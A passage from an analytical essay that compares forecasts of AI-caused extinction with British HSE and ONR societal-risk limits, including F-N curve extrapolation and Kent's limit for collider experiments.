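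| 100 | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 9,100 years |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |

The last column gives the F-N curve. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph, and the plant fails to meet the limit if its curve rises above the line at any point.

In its 2001 document, HSE gave only one point on such a line. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The plant in the example meets this limit, because its accidents of that size have a frequency of 1 in 9,100 a year.

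### Canvey Island and the British criteria

HSE's figure comes from a study of Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, the study began with a proposal to withdraw planning permission for another oil refinery, and the first report came out in 1978. After safety improvements, HSE put the chance of an accident that could cause more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

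The number therefore reflects a political decision about one group of existing plants. HSE compared it with the standard for the Thames Barrier, whose designers had to keep the chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 a year was perhaps the highest risk of a major disaster that society would tolerate when it has little choice, and that society might reasonably demand a lower risk when it has a choice, as with nuclear power.

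The nuclear criterion is stricter. ONR's 2026 draft applies it to the total frequency of accidents at a site that would cause 100 or more deaths from radiation, including deaths from cancer years later. The upper level, above which the risk is unacceptable, is 1 in 100,000 a year. The lower level, below which inspectors turn to other matters, is 1 in 10 million a year.

HSE has enforced its societal limit less firmly than its individual one. Its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites said that HSE did not enforce reductions in purely societal risks, and that operators should voluntarily take measures whose cost was low or reasonable. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) points out that this guidance calls risks above the line "uncomfortably high" instead of "intolerable". Large death tolls still matter to the ALARP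 test. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes advice that the judgement of gross disproportion should reflect the possibility of many people "being killed in one go".

### Comparing the forecasts with the limits as written

Extinction would exceed both the 50-death and 100-death thresholds, so forecasts of it can be compared with both societal limits without adjustment. The table gives each forecast as a multiple of each limit.

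| Forecast | Yearly probability | Individual limit (1 in 10,000) | HSE, 50 or more deaths (1 in 5,000) | ONR, 100 or more deaths (1 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | At least 1 in 95 | 105 | 53 | 1,050 |
| Tournament experts | 1 in 2,600 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 38 |
| Superforecasters | 1 in 20,500 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.9 |
| Sceptical group | 1 in 64,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

The superforecasters' estimate is in the tolerable band for individual risk and below HSE's societal limit, but it is nearly five times ONR's upper level. Even the sceptical group's estimate is above that level. ONR's levels apply to a single site, so if five developers each caused a fifth of the superforecasters' risk, each would be just under the upper level and at about 98 times the lower one.

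HSE's societal limit is twice as lenient as its individual limit. An extinction risk of 1 in 7,000 a year would meet the societal limit but exceed the individual one. HSE set the societal limit for accidents at industrial sites, where a person living nearby might well survive an accident that killed 50 others.

HSE's criterion covers every accident that kills 50 or more people, not just extinction. The superforecasters' 2.13% probability of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity comes to about 1 in 3,600 a year, above HSE's limit. The deaths could be spread over five years, so some of these catastrophes might not count as a single accident, but the superforecasters' estimate is no longer clearly within the limit.

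Smaller disasters have an even greater effect. The expert panel's 62% chance of an AI event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 is about 4% a year at a constant rate, nearly 200 times HSE's limit. The true multiple could be much lower, because some of these events might kill nobody. An accident with 50 deaths counts in full towards this limit, even though it adds almost nothing to the average person's risk.

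### Extending the line to eight billion deaths

As written, HSE's limit is the same for an accident that kills 50 people and one that kills everybody. Finding a stricter limit for larger accidents means drawing a line through HSE's point. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, an engineering textbook, explains that such a line needs a base point and a slope. If F₀ is the limit for N₀ deaths and α is the slope, the limit for N deaths is

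F = F₀ × (N₀/N)^α

In its guidance for chemical sites, HSE assumed a slope of one, so an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. For eight billion deaths this gives

F = 1/5,000 × 50/8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻¹²

or 1.25 in a trillion per year. To stay within this limit, the chance of extinction by 2100 would have to be below about 1 in 11 billion. The superforecasters' estimate is 39 million times too high. Even the lowest estimate that Hadshar lists, about 1 in 20 million a year, is 40,000 times too high.

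With a slope of one, the limit allows the same average number of deaths per year for accidents of any size. HSE's point allows 50 deaths every 5,000 years, an average of one death a century, and the extrapolated limit for extinction allows the same average. A limit on individual risk doesn't cap the average number of deaths, because the number it allows grows with the number of people exposed.

| Limit | Average deaths a year at the limit | Yearly limit for extinction |
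|---|---|---|
| Individual, intolerable | 800,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Individual, broadly acceptable | 8,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| HSE, 50 deaths | 0.01 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² |
| ONR, upper level, 100 deaths | 0.001 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ |
| ONR, lower level, 100 deaths | 0.00001 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The last three rows assume that each accident kills exactly the stated number of people, and extrapolate with a slope of one.

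For an accident that kills everyone exposed to it, HSE's individual and societal limits for intolerable risk are both once in 10,000 years when 100 people are exposed. The societal limit is stricter when more people are exposed, and 80 million times stricter when the whole world is.

A steeper slope lowers the limit further. *Flood risk evaluation* calls a slope of one "risk neutral" and a slope of two "risk averse". With a slope of two, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. The Netherlands has used this slope for industrial installations, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for one death. At 100 deaths the Dutch limit is 1 in 10 million, the same as ONR's lower level. At eight billion deaths it is about 1.6 × 10⁻²³. Even if we keep HSE's point and change only the slope, the limit for extinction drops from 1.25 × 10⁻¹² to about 8 × 10⁻²¹, 160 million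 times lower.

### Kent's limit for physics experiments

A debate about particle colliders led to a similarly tiny limit by a different argument. Before experiments began at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, physicists examined the speculative danger that its collisions might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group used astronomical observations to argue that the chance was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and called this bound safe.

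In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) multiplied that bound by the world's population, then six billion, and got an average of 120 deaths. He thought no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. People usually dislike a small chance of a huge loss at least as much as a certain loss of the same average size, so he concluded that the bound alone was not reassuring. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd".

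To find an acceptable level of risk, Kent started from British policy on radioactive waste. As he read it, the policy capped the annual risk of killing about five people at one in a million. The world's population was roughly a billion times larger, so he divided one in a million by a billion to get 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He then argued that the acceptable risk should be far lower than that, because people are averse to very large losses.

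Kent also considered people not yet born. If the human population stayed at its present size for another billion years, extinction would mean the loss of about 10¹⁷ lives, and the limit would fall to 10⁻²² a year. He called this calculation crude and acknowledged that it is unclear who suffers the loss if future people never exist.

Kent saw several objections to his limit. One was that a small chance of a discovery that saves many lives could outweigh an even smaller chance of disaster. He replied that this could only show that the risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible. Some people also think an artificial risk is acceptable if it is much smaller than the natural ones we can't avoid. He cited an estimate that an asteroid ten kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, a far higher risk than his limit allows.

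The collider figures were also upper bounds, and the physicists thought the true risk was probably zero. Most AI forecasts are estimates of the risk itself, so someone who accepts them cannot also assume that the true risk is probably zero.

### Mixing individual and societal limits

Stanley and colleagues, who advise chemical companies on safety, often see engineers confuse the two kinds of limit. A limit on individual risk stays the same however many people are exposed, but a common mistake is to assume that if the limit for one person is 1 in 100,000 a year, the limit for ten people must be 1 in a million.

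The same mistake is easy to make with extinction. Dividing the individual limit of one in ten thousand a year by eight billion people gives 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year. No societal criterion supports this figure, although it looks like a societal limit. It is a hundred times stricter than the limit extrapolated from HSE's point.

Kent comes close to this mistake. The policy he used limits the risk to the people most exposed to a waste site, a group he estimates at between a few and a few hundred people. The one-in-a-million limit applies to each of them, whether there are five or 300. Starting from 300 deaths instead of five would give a limit of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is sixty times looser. His result therefore depends heavily on the accident size he treats as typical, although both limits are far below any of the AI forecasts above.

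The opposite mistake is to call a hazard tolerable after checking only the individual risk. Stanley and colleagues want operators to check both, and give two formulas:

average deaths a year = N × F

individual risk = (N × F)/P

where P is the number of people who share the risk. (They call the first quantity societal risk, although here that term means the frequency alone.) If an accident kills everyone exposed, N equals P and the individual risk is simply F. The number of deaths cancels out, so the result is the same for a village of 100 people as for the whole world.

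### Testing the extrapolation

In 2001 HSE wrote that its societal criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Those accidents are much more like a refinery explosion than like human extinction, so the criterion may be even less valid for extinction.

The starting point is uncertain too. In 1992 HSE described how a committee on the transport of dangerous substances had used the Canvey study to set a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 500 deaths. The 2001 document gives the same frequency for only 50 deaths. Starting from the 1992 figure would give a limit for extinction of 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, ten times looser than the limit based on the 2001 figure.

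Experience can inform the limit at the lower end of the line. HSE reported that chemical accidents killing 100 or more people happened somewhere in the world about once every four years. But the graph that Stanley and colleagues reproduce from HSE's guidance stops at 1,000 deaths. Extending it to eight billion means applying it to a death toll eight million times larger, where no record exists of accidents or of which risks society has tolerated.

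The choice of slope is a value judgement, so accident records can't determine it. With a slope of two, one accident with 100 deaths counts as much as 10,000 accidents with one death each. The thesis *How safe is safe enough?* points out that Dutch policy is inconsistent, because the industrial limits give extra weight to large death tolls while the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences count every death equally. In Britain, HSE came to prefer the average number of deaths after researchers questioned an explicit penalty for large accidents.

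HSE's reasons for giving large accidents extra weight also fit extinction poorly. Public fear, political upheaval and the cost of an emergency all require survivors. The strongest reason to treat extinction as especially bad, which Kent raised, is that no future generations would exist. That would justify a sudden drop in the limit at the point where nobody survives, but a straight line has no such drop. With a slope of one, the limit for killing 99% of humanity is only 1% higher than the limit for killing everyone.

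Nobody could show by calculation alone that an AI system meets a limit of one in a trillion, because the chance of a mistake in the calculation would be far greater. Kent makes a similar point about the collider bounds, which are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them.

For the worst accidents, ONR's 2026 draft also asks operators to show that they have "practically eliminated" any sequence of faults that could lead to a large or early release of radioactivity. The operator must show that the sequence is physically impossible, or that safety measures make it extremely unlikely "with a high degree of confidence". A very low probability is not enough in the second case, because ONR also wants engineering arguments. HSE accepts that society may refuse a hazard because its consequences are too extreme, however unlikely they are. An AI developer held to either standard would have to explain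 what prevents the catastrophe, and could not rely on a forecast that it is unlikely.
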